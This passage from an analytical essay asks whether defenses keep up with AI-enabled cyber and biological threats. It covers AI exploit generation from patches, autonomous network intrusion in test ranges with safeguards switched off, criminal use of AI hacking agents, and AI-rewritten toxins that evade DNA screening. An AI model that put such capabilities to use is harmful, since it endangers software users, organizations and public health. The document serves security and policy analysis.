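| Memory errors: safe languages | Yes | Yes, before 1988 | Slowly, program by program | Yes, where programmers use them |

Some defense existed in almost every case, which supports the weak version of the symmetry argument. The columns on timing and reach provide little support for the strong version.

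### Why counting the cases would mislead

Adding up the rows would not give a reliable success rate, because the result depends on which cases are included and the date at which each is judged. The V-1 was a frightening success in June 1944 but close to a failure by the end of August. Smallpox vaccination looked like a disappointment in 1900 and a triumph by 1980, while penicillin looked more successful at first than it did later.

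Survival distorts the record too. Suppose 1,000 worlds each meet five dangerous inventions, and each invention has a one in five chance of destroying the world that meets it. About 328 worlds survive all five. Historians in every one of those worlds can truthfully write that people have overcome every such danger so far, and they will be tempted to conclude that the dangers were small. Our own past wasn't necessarily as risky as theirs, but our survival alone can't show that it was safer. A count of nuclear wars, for example, leaves out close calls such as the one in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

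The distortion is weaker for disasters that leave witnesses, but still present. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, and together with other new diseases and conquest it destroyed whole societies in the Americas. Jenner's vaccine came 276 years later, so the people of the Aztec capital never had a defense. A history of smallpox that ends with its eradication describes how things turned out for the survivors' descendants.

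Other gaps in the record make the past look worse than it was. Lists of famous threats rarely include weapons that failed or that somebody decided not to build, so they overstate how often a new idea becomes a serious danger. Baldwin, for example, told the Commons that he knew of at least three inventions proposed for use in World War I that nobody used.

A fairer test would choose threats without regard to how they turned out. For example, a researcher could take every new weapon that alarmed a parliament in 1900, 1930 and 1960, and follow each for fifty years. The ten cases in the table weren't chosen this way, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a defense is to come in time for the next threat. But the night raids of 1940 are still a counterexample to the claim that defenses have always arrived before serious harm.

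## Whether AI fixes software flaws as fast as it finds them

Defenses should be more likely to arrive in time in software than in any other field. Researchers have also measured how much AI helps attackers and defenders more carefully in computer security than in most other fields.

Before users are safe from a flaw, someone has to discover it, verify that it is real, and disclose it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write a patch, and every user has to install it. An attacker needs far less cooperation, because they only have to find the flaw, or learn about it from a published fix, and build a working attack.

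AI speeds up searching, testing and writing code, which helps both attackers and defenders. It does much less to shorten the delay when a volunteer has 40 bug reports to read or a factory restarts its machines only twice a year, and these delays mainly hold up defenders. The symmetry argument therefore depends on how much of the time between finding a flaw and installing the fix goes into work that AI can do.

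### Repairs in contests

The best results for defenders come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (77 percent) and repaired 43 (61 percent), taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. A year earlier, the semifinalists' systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent. In the final, the systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and wrote patches for 11.

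By 2025, AI systems could repair about four out of five of the planted flaws they found. But the organizers counted a patch if it stopped the flaw and passed their tests. They didn't require a maintainer to read and accept it or a user to install it.

Unlike the finalists, the teams in *Cybersecurity AI* had opponents trying to break in while they worked. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical servers and had 15 minutes. Each team used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to defend its own server and attack the other's. Defenders started with the administrator's password, while attackers had only a network address.

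That gave each side 46 attempts. Attackers got in 13 times, or 28 percent. Defenders patched at least one flaw 25 times, or 54 percent, a statistically significant lead. But when the researchers counted only patches that left the service fully available, the defenders' success rate fell to 24 percent. When they also required that no attacker had got in, it fell to 15 percent. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28 percent.

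This is fair evidence against a very large advantage for attackers, but it doesn't show that the two sides were equal. In the strictest comparison, attackers succeeded 13 times and defenders 7. With so few attempts, a real advantage could easily look like chance. Many matches also tested very little, because the most common result was a draw in which neither side captured anything.

### The queue behind Project Glasswing

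Outside a contest, a program's maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, and for open-source software they are often volunteers. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its models to search more than a thousand open-source projects for flaws. Six outside security firms check many of the results and write reports for the maintainers, who receive far more reports than they are used to.

Coopersmith (2026) relayed the first figures to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or about 6 percent.

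Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three reasons for the low number of patches. One is ordinary waiting time, since researchers by convention give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and Anthropic had announced the project only six weeks earlier. Another is that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. The third is that open-source maintainers already had too much to do. Several told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

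The autumn figures allow a test of the first reason. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. That share had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Every flaw reported by May 22 had been with its maintainers for at least 164 days by then. Even if all 629 patches went to those first 1,596 reports, 967 of the reports would have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the 967 probably didn't need one, because about 70 percent of the reports as of May had gone out without independent checking, and Anthropic later removed many duplicates from its totals. Still, the ordinary 90-day disclosure period can't explain a gap that lasts so much longer. Anthropic also acknowledged in November that it still hadn't published some serious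 flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

Much of the delay in fixing flaws comes before maintainers start work, and writing the patch doesn't seem to take most of the time. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, although this average leaves out flaws not yet fixed. By November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws to maintainers, partly because it and the firms lacked the staff to report more. It sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, and these may include false alarms.

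Flaws get fixed faster when the organization that finds them also owns the code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for companies to scan their own software, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with it. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An internal issue may be much less serious than a flaw in a program that millions of people use, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Mozilla's record month of Firefox repairs fits the same pattern. A company can tell its paid programmers to fix a hundred flaws this week, which nobody can do with volunteers.

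### Disputed counts

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, has repeatedly questioned Anthropic's figures. Anthropic publishes a ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can check its totals. In June, VulnCheck found 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, although Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026) repeated the comparison in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's dashboard then showed 421 patches, but the ledger showed only 202.

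Garrity also found that Claude overestimated how serious the flaws were. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. In 18 cases someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

Some of Garrity's other comparisons are less convincing. He calculated that 0.8 percent of all 26,153 findings had been fixed, but most of the findings were possible flaws that no person had yet checked. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten checked flaws were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a withdrawal is not necessarily a false alarm, because under the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry can count as withdrawn simply because someone edited the details and created a new one.

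The two main criticisms have opposite effects on the case for defense. If the ledger's patch records were accurate, repair was even slower than Anthropic reported, which weakens the case. The case is stronger if the maintainers were right about severity, because the unrepaired flaws were then less dangerous than the announcements suggested, though the backlog would remain either way.

A backlog of unrepaired flaws also becomes more dangerous as models improve. When attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, defenders benefit only if they repair them first. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), different searchers are now finding the same flaw more often. An attacker's model may therefore also have found a flaw that has waited five months for a volunteer.

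### From patch to exploit in hours

Once a patch is released, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit the flaw on machines that haven't installed it. This used to take skilled people a long time. In the security company Mandiant's 2020 analysis of 25 flaws, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues tested how well AI can turn security patches into exploits. They gave several Claude models 18 recent patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A model succeeded if its exploit worked on the unpatched version.

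| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Time | First in under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours | Hours |
| Cost | Not reported | $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit |

Anthropic's public models did much worse, even with their safeguards turned off. Opus 4.8, the best of them, built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

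Keeping the source code private gave Windows only limited protection. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. An administrator who installs patches in the order Microsoft's ratings suggest may now leave dangerous flaws until last.

The experiment measured only one part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's script engine running on its own, without a full browser's other protections. The Windows exploits gave full control of a computer only to someone who could already run a program on it. A real attacker also has to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection.

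In October, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, used GLM 5.3 to attack the whole Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The Chinese company Z.ai had released the model in August, and anyone can download it. The researchers tested the six versions of the browser released between September 17 and October 26. For each one, the model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies that ran the model for the researchers blocked the work.

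The $1,000 doesn't include the cost of getting started. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser as on Firefox and failed to break into it, although they think a better model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

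The two experiments also suggest how long early access lasts. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. In November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about seven in eight of its reports on open-source software still had no known patch. By Toner's reasoning, maintainers needed either a longer buffer or much more help during the one they had.

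### How long users are exposed

These results make it possible to estimate the exposed period. When an attacker works from a published fix, the exposed period is the time a user takes to get the patch minus the time the attacker takes to build the exploit.

The Firefox patches in Anthropic's experiment reached users a median of 19 days after the fix appeared in the public source code. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which manages updates for organizations, typically offers a patch to 90 percent of a customer's computers within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. The table compares those schedules with the hospital average of 471 days that Guo and colleagues cited, assuming that Firefox users restart as soon as the update arrives.

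| User | Patch in place after | If an exploit takes 30 days | If an exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows computer that waits for the forced restart | 11 days | Safe, with 19 days to spare | Exposed for 10 days |
| Firefox user, median patch | 19 days | Safe, with 11 days to spare | Exposed for 18 days |
| Hospital system | 471 days | Exposed for 441 days | Exposed for 470 days |

Faster exploits make the biggest difference to people who update fairly promptly. The hospital was already exposed for more than a year, and AI adds only 29 days. The Windows and Firefox users used to finish updating well before a typical attacker had a working exploit. Now they finish well after, so updating fairly promptly no longer guarantees safety. Hospitals are still much easier targets.

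People who are exposed aren't necessarily attacked. An exploit exists for only some patches, and in the June experiment the model failed on more than half of them. An attacker with a working exploit still needs time to use it against many people, so the figures are best read as the longest time an attacker could have.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which shortens but doesn't eliminate the delay between a fix becoming public and users being able to install it. If a fix becomes public the day after an update, users have to wait six days for it. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to develop an attack from the fix has four to five and a half days to use it before users can install the update. The wait can be longer if the fix has to go through a test version first.

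### Zero Energy

An exploit gets an attacker through one barrier. The UK's AI Security Institute uses simulated company networks, called hacking ranges, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones, which represented a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted flaw.

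The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

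The institute switched off safeguards that OpenAI's public version has for the test. A setup error also gave the model a head start. More important for the balance between attack and defense, the simulated company had no security team to investigate an odd login, disconnect a computer or call in outside help.

The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can get through a well-built network on its own when nobody is monitoring it. Many organizations are in roughly that position at night and on weekends. The result is much weaker evidence about a bank with staff on duty around the clock, or a company whose own AI monitors the network. To measure the balance between attack and defense, researchers would need to put a capable defender in the same range, as *Cybersecurity AI* did on a small scale with a weaker model. They would also need to count how often the defender interrupted ordinary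 work by mistake.

### Shorter deadlines

Two organizations that search for flaws responded to this evidence in November 2026 by giving maintainers less time to fix them. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced new rules for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. It considers zero a reasonable estimate of the time between a patch and an exploit, which would make the exposed period at least as long as the patch gap.

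Project Zero used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it before publishing a flaw's details. Under the new rules, it publishes them 90 days after reporting the flaw, whether or not anyone has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is cutting its limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027.

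A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, because secrecy then protects users less, and publication lets users take precautions such as switching off the affected feature. But a shorter deadline doesn't provide more people to write patches. Suppose a maintainer can deal with five reports a month and receives eight. Cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 still leaves three reports unresolved each month, and attackers can read about them two months sooner.

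Software makers raised similar objections when Project Zero consulted them. They worried that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their methods. A strict deadline might also lead programmers to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others, and a company that couldn't meet it might stop trying. Partly for these reasons, Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages. Anthropic allows extra time for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. It also suggests a patch where it can and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports.

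### Faster updates and safer languages

Software makers can shorten the patch gap without requiring users to do more. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping a security fix out of the public source code until the update is ready to ship. For the Firefox patches in Anthropic's experiment, this would have removed the median wait of 19 days and left only the time users took to restart. However, fewer outsiders could check the fix before release, and outside review is one of the main attractions of open-source software.

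A rushed patch can break the software it is meant to fix. In the attack-and-defense contests, defenders applied patches in 25 cases, but the service stayed fully available in only 11 of them. A hospital with that record would lose its systems to its own patches more often than to intruders. Updates can therefore get much faster only if testing does too, or if administrators can easily undo a bad update. For some flaws, a company can turn off the affected part of the program until it has tested a patch.

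The number of patches is also growing. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organizations published in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This suggests that defenders are finding more flaws, but each published flaw also means another update for somebody to install.

Xiao and colleagues think creating fewer flaws is a more lasting remedy. They recommend moving critical parts of programs to memory-safe languages such as Rust, and they also suggest hardware and software protections that block whole families of exploits. Preventing a flaw avoids the human delays in reporting it, patching it and restarting the affected systems.

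The flaws Anthropic has published give a rough idea of how much this could achieve. About two thirds of the 95 listed under standard public identifiers in early November were memory errors, close to Microsoft's share in 2019. The true share may be lower, because memory errors often crash the program, so automated searches can confirm them more easily.

Safe languages would not have prevented the other third of the flaws. One of these was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library checked certificates incorrectly, a kind of mistake a programmer can make in any language. The maintainers have fixed it, but device makers still have to include the new version in an update, and owners have to install it.

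## Which organizations are protected, and what attacks have been seen

Organizations differ greatly in how quickly they install fixes. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone focus on the slow ones, which they call trailing-edge organizations. These run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. A leading-edge organization, such as Google, expects attacks, pays for strong defenses and can change its systems quickly when the threat changes. Murphy and Stone write mainly about companies, but many hospitals and local governments are trailing-edge too.

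Trailing-edge organizations are common. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

### Why small targets may stop being safe

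Many of these organizations have escaped serious attacks so far, and Murphy and Stone think this is largely because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time. They call this "security by obscurity".

For example, suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of extorting $20,000 from a small firm, so an attempt brings in $2,000 on average. If the attempt takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth making. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $50, it becomes profitable. Halving the attacker's chance of success would still leave an average of $1,000 per attempt. To make the attack unprofitable again, the firm would have to cut that chance to below 0.25 percent.

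Murphy and Stone also expect AI to increase attacks by letting people without technical training attempt them and by making attackers harder to identify. Investigators rely on clues such as reused malware and the hours a group works, but an AI agent can write new code and work around the clock.

Patches from a large software maker protect these organizations only after someone there installs them. In 2017, the WannaCry attack encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, although the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom.

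Well-funded organizations can still be breached after a warning. In March 2017 the US government alerted the credit agency Equifax to a serious flaw in software it used. Equifax's staff began patching at once but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it that May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not acted on it.

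Murphy and Stone therefore advise trailing-edge organizations to aim for faster repairs and more resilient software than even today's best defenders have. They also want governments to push companies to modernize, because companies tend to raise their security spending only after an attack. Their paper makes a strong case that these organizations are exposed, but its prediction of many more attacks depended on criminals getting capable models and choosing to use them.

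### Record repairs in the summer of 2026

Some criminals were already using AI before the powerful models of 2026 came out. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a figure that covers only what one company detected.

The most visible change in the summer was in software repairs. Before June, a typical monthly update from Microsoft contained about 100 security advisories. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one from October.

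Three groups of researchers compared the growth in published flaws with the growth in flaws that attackers are known to have used: Cisco's security research unit, Talos (reported by Hinton); VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*); and Google's threat researchers (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

| Count | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, from Garrity | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
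| Talos, from Hinton | October 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, from Greig | January–August 2026 with all of 2025 | Doubled between January and August | 141, compared with 127 |

The monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about two thirds from 2025 to 2026, based on Google's figures for all of 2025 and eight months of 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's own figure for the growth as almost 100 percent. Exploitation therefore rose in 2026, although more slowly than disclosure by most of these measures.

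The gap between the two growth rates is weak evidence that people were safer. The share of flaws exploited can fall just because researchers publish more flaws, as in Mosk's comparison of technology firms. A flaw that criminals used against ten companies also counts the same as one they used against ten thousand.

The UK's count of serious incidents was steadier in 2026, after a sharp rise that came before Mythos Preview and that year's other powerful models. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. That is about four a week, and The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported about the same rate when the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke at a conference in 2026.

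### The rise since September

On November 3, 2026, the NCSC launched its Annual Review. Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The review predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they control their own systems, but added that this advantage was "not a given" and would require investment.

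Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The Annual Review had covered the year to August 31, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), so its coverage ended just before the rise began.

The attackers used software that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. The model plans a series of steps, runs the tools against a target, and uses the results to choose what to try next. Developers built this software for authorized security testing. The best known example is ARTEX, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. Criminals paired such software with cheap open models, or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers.

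The NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists default passwords and login details that programmers had accidentally left in shared code among them. Some attacks took services offline, and others gave intruders access they could use later.

The AI agents try every login and entry point they can find, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. It also wrote that organizations could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen by following standard security advice (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). David Chismon, one of the NCSC post's three authors, doubts that defenders can yet trust AI to act on its own.

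A defense against these attacks has existed for years, but it hasn't reached everyone. A noisy attack is easier to catch only if the organization monitors for intruders, and Murphy and Stone report that many trailing-edge companies have no software to detect them. The NCSC's account also supports their argument about obscurity, because the NCSC says a forgotten key that "might once have gone unnoticed for years" can now be found in minutes.

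### Why attacks didn't rise sooner

One explanation for the quiet summer is that defense was working. Microsoft repaired more than 2,000 flaws in two months, and attackers are known to have used only four of them before the repairs. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. He concluded that giving defenders advanced models was more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But the figures would be the same if attackers had never looked for those flaws, so we can't tell from them how many attacks the repairs prevented.

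Another explanation is that attackers did not need new methods. The security analyst Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase in the use of zero-days and guessed that flaws several years old still gave criminals enough to exploit. Someone who can get in with a default password has little reason to pay for an AI model to search for an unknown flaw. VulnCheck's figures fit this explanation, since the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 29 percent in 2025 to 23 percent in the first half of 2026.

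Google's researchers also found that attackers were mostly using flaws that were already public. In one case, an AI agent working for defenders found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Google thinks AI may be making it easier to turn published fixes into attacks, which is consistent with the experiments on the patch gap.

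The effect may also have been delayed. In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. A flaw published in August might therefore not appear in the exploitation figures until November. Garrity warned that it was too early to say whether exploitation would catch up with disclosure.

Attackers may also have needed time to adopt the tools. The best open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed ones, so by autumn criminals could run models nearly as good as those leading companies had in spring. The timing fits the rise the NCSC saw but doesn't prove that better open models caused it.

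The NCSC's findings favor a combination of the last two explanations. Attackers were late to adopt AI agents, and then used them on old weaknesses. Record patching is therefore not a reliable sign that harm will fall. A company can install all 1,415 of Microsoft's October fixes and still lose its files because an employee left a password in shared code.

### What ransomware figures add

Many ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, now also steal data and threaten to publish it. They list victims on public "leak sites" to pressure them. Security companies count these listings, which gives a rough measure of attacks that doesn't depend on victims reporting them.

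Comparitech found 2,627 claimed ransomware attacks from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). For the same quarter, Nord Security counted 2,894, a rise of 50 percent (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*). Check Point counted 2,830, its highest total for any quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

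AI may have contributed. In July researchers identified JadePuffer, a campaign they believe was the first ransomware attack run entirely by AI. But Nord's researchers gave explanations that don't involve AI. Police had broken up several large gangs, which kept the 2025 figures low, and new gangs had since replaced them. Two of the biggest gangs were also competing for members and victims. And some attackers had stopped encrypting files and only stole them, which is quicker. Attackers got in through familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, accounts without two-factor authentication, and unpatched flaws.

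Check Point counted 1,042 victims in August and 824 in September, even though the NCSC began to see more AI-assisted attacks in September. The drop is weak evidence against a link between AI-assisted attacks and victim numbers, because gangs may list a victim weeks after breaking in, and many of the attacks the NCSC described may not have involved ransomware.

The figures by sector are mixed too. Claimed attacks rose from the previous quarter by 50 percent in education, 39 percent in healthcare and 36 percent in government, compared with 27 percent overall. Murphy and Stone would predict these above-average increases. But the biggest increases were in finance (72 percent) and technology (70 percent), which include some of the best defended companies in the world. These sectors also contain many small firms, so researchers would need figures by organization size and security quality to tell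 whether trailing-edge organizations suffered most.

A more hopeful trend is that fewer victims are paying. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, estimates that close to a quarter of the victims paid in one gang's first mass data theft, in 2021. This kind of extortion was much less effective by the gang's fifth such campaign, in late 2025, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026).

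Lower payments don't necessarily mean less harm. If the number of victims rises from 100 to 150 while the share who pay falls from 30 to 20 percent, 30 victims pay in both years, but 50 more organizations have had their data stolen. WannaCry, an extreme example, did about $16,000 of damage for every dollar the attackers collected. To tell whether harm has risen, researchers would need to know what victims spent on recovery, how long their services were down, and what happened to the people whose data the gangs published.

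### What incident counts miss

A count of attacks includes only those that somebody noticed and reported, so it misses a spy who reads a company's email for two years undetected. Noisy AI agents are easy to catch, so they may make up a larger share of known attacks than of all attacks. The UK's figure for nationally significant incidents also leaves out smaller ones, such as a dentist or village school losing its records.

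Victims often do not disclose attacks. They had confirmed 247, or about 9 percent, of the 2,627 attacks that gangs claimed in Comparitech's count. *Ransomware's invisible majority* (Sandle, 2026) reports a 77 percent increase in claimed attacks that victims had not disclosed, and raises particular concern about smaller businesses. The gangs' claims can also mislead. One gang published most of its victims for the quarter in a single batch in July, apparently from older cases, and a victim who pays quickly may never appear on a leak site.

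Official lists of exploited flaws are incomplete too. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck used decoy computers to observe attackers using 61 newly exploited flaws. The US government's list included 12 of these, so an administrator who patched only the flaws on that list would have missed the other 49.

Even a perfect count of attacks would not show what AI had changed, because no one can know how many attacks there would have been in 2026 without it. Suppose attacks rise from 100 to 150 in a year. If the ransomware gangs' recovery alone would have raised them to 110, AI may have added 40. If the recovery would have raised them to 160, defenders' use of AI may have prevented more attacks than criminals' use of it caused.

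A fairer comparison would need similar organizations with different levels of protection. The UK government plans to spend £70 million on a center that will use AI to look for security weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. An earlier pilot on government networks found hundreds of possible security problems. If the center offered help to hospitals in random order, researchers could compare break-ins and lost working days between hospitals it had already helped and those still waiting. They would also have to check whether each hospital had fixed what the center found.

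## Whether biological defenses can be ready in time

A hospital that falls behind on software updates can disconnect a computer until someone installs the fix. People can't isolate themselves from an infectious disease so easily, and a vaccine takes much longer to test than a patch. AI can speed up vaccine design, but someone still has to test the vaccine, manufacture it, deliver it and persuade people to take it.

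### What took a year in 2020

COVID-19 is the best-documented case of fast vaccine development. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and within two days the American company Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design. US regulators authorized the vaccine that December.

| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | January 11 to January 13 | 2 |
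| Making test doses and preparing the first trial | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Early trials | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial and authorization | July 27 to December 18 | 144 |

If AI had cut the design time to zero, authorization would have come after 340 days instead of 342.

The two-day figure is a little misleading, because researchers had already spent years learning how to make vaccines against related coronaviruses. AI could save much more time on an unfamiliar virus, or on one like HIV, for which nobody has found a working vaccine. In those cases, it could help create a defense that might not otherwise exist, although the later steps would still take time.

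Some of that time is hard to compress. In its trial, Moderna gave 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, then had to wait until enough of them caught the virus. Regulators also wanted two months of safety data on at least half of the volunteers. AI may help a company choose trial sites where the virus is spreading, but it can't show in a week what a vaccine does to people over two months. The companies saved time in other ways, such as by manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, while governments carried much of the financial risk.

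An authorized vaccine doesn't protect people until they receive it. COVID-19 vaccines reached people much faster than smallpox vaccination had, but at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Hong Kong had plenty of vaccine, but most residents over 80 still hadn't taken any when a large outbreak began in early 2022. The city then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates in the world.

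The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days after scientists recognize a new threat. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that meeting this target for COVID-19 would have saved about eight million lives. The plan depends on work done before an outbreak, such as developing prototype vaccines for virus families and keeping trial sites and factories ready.

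Suppose a virus has infected 100 people when the 100 days begin, and the total doubles every week. By day 100, when the vaccine is ready, about 2 million people have caught it. If AI cuts two days from the design work, the vaccine is ready on day 98, when the total is about 1.6 million. Slowing the spread would prevent far more infections. If the total doubled every two weeks instead, about 14,000 people would have caught the virus by day 100, even with no improvement in design.

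*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) therefore calls for faster laboratory testing, factories that can switch products, and regulation that can keep up with AI. Testing, manufacturing and regulation are also the parts of the COVID-19 timeline where the most days could be saved.

### A flaw in DNA screening and its repair

Screening DNA orders can stop an attack before anyone falls ill. Someone who wants to turn a digital design into a real toxin or virus usually needs DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialized companies. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with sequences from known toxins and pathogens.

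In the fall of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI could rewrite a toxin so that the software no longer recognized it. This would be like paraphrasing a sentence to get past a plagiarism checker. The AI would change the protein's building blocks but keep its shape and perhaps its harmful effect.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this with design software that anyone can download. They generated roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and ran them through the screening tools that DNA companies use. They worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

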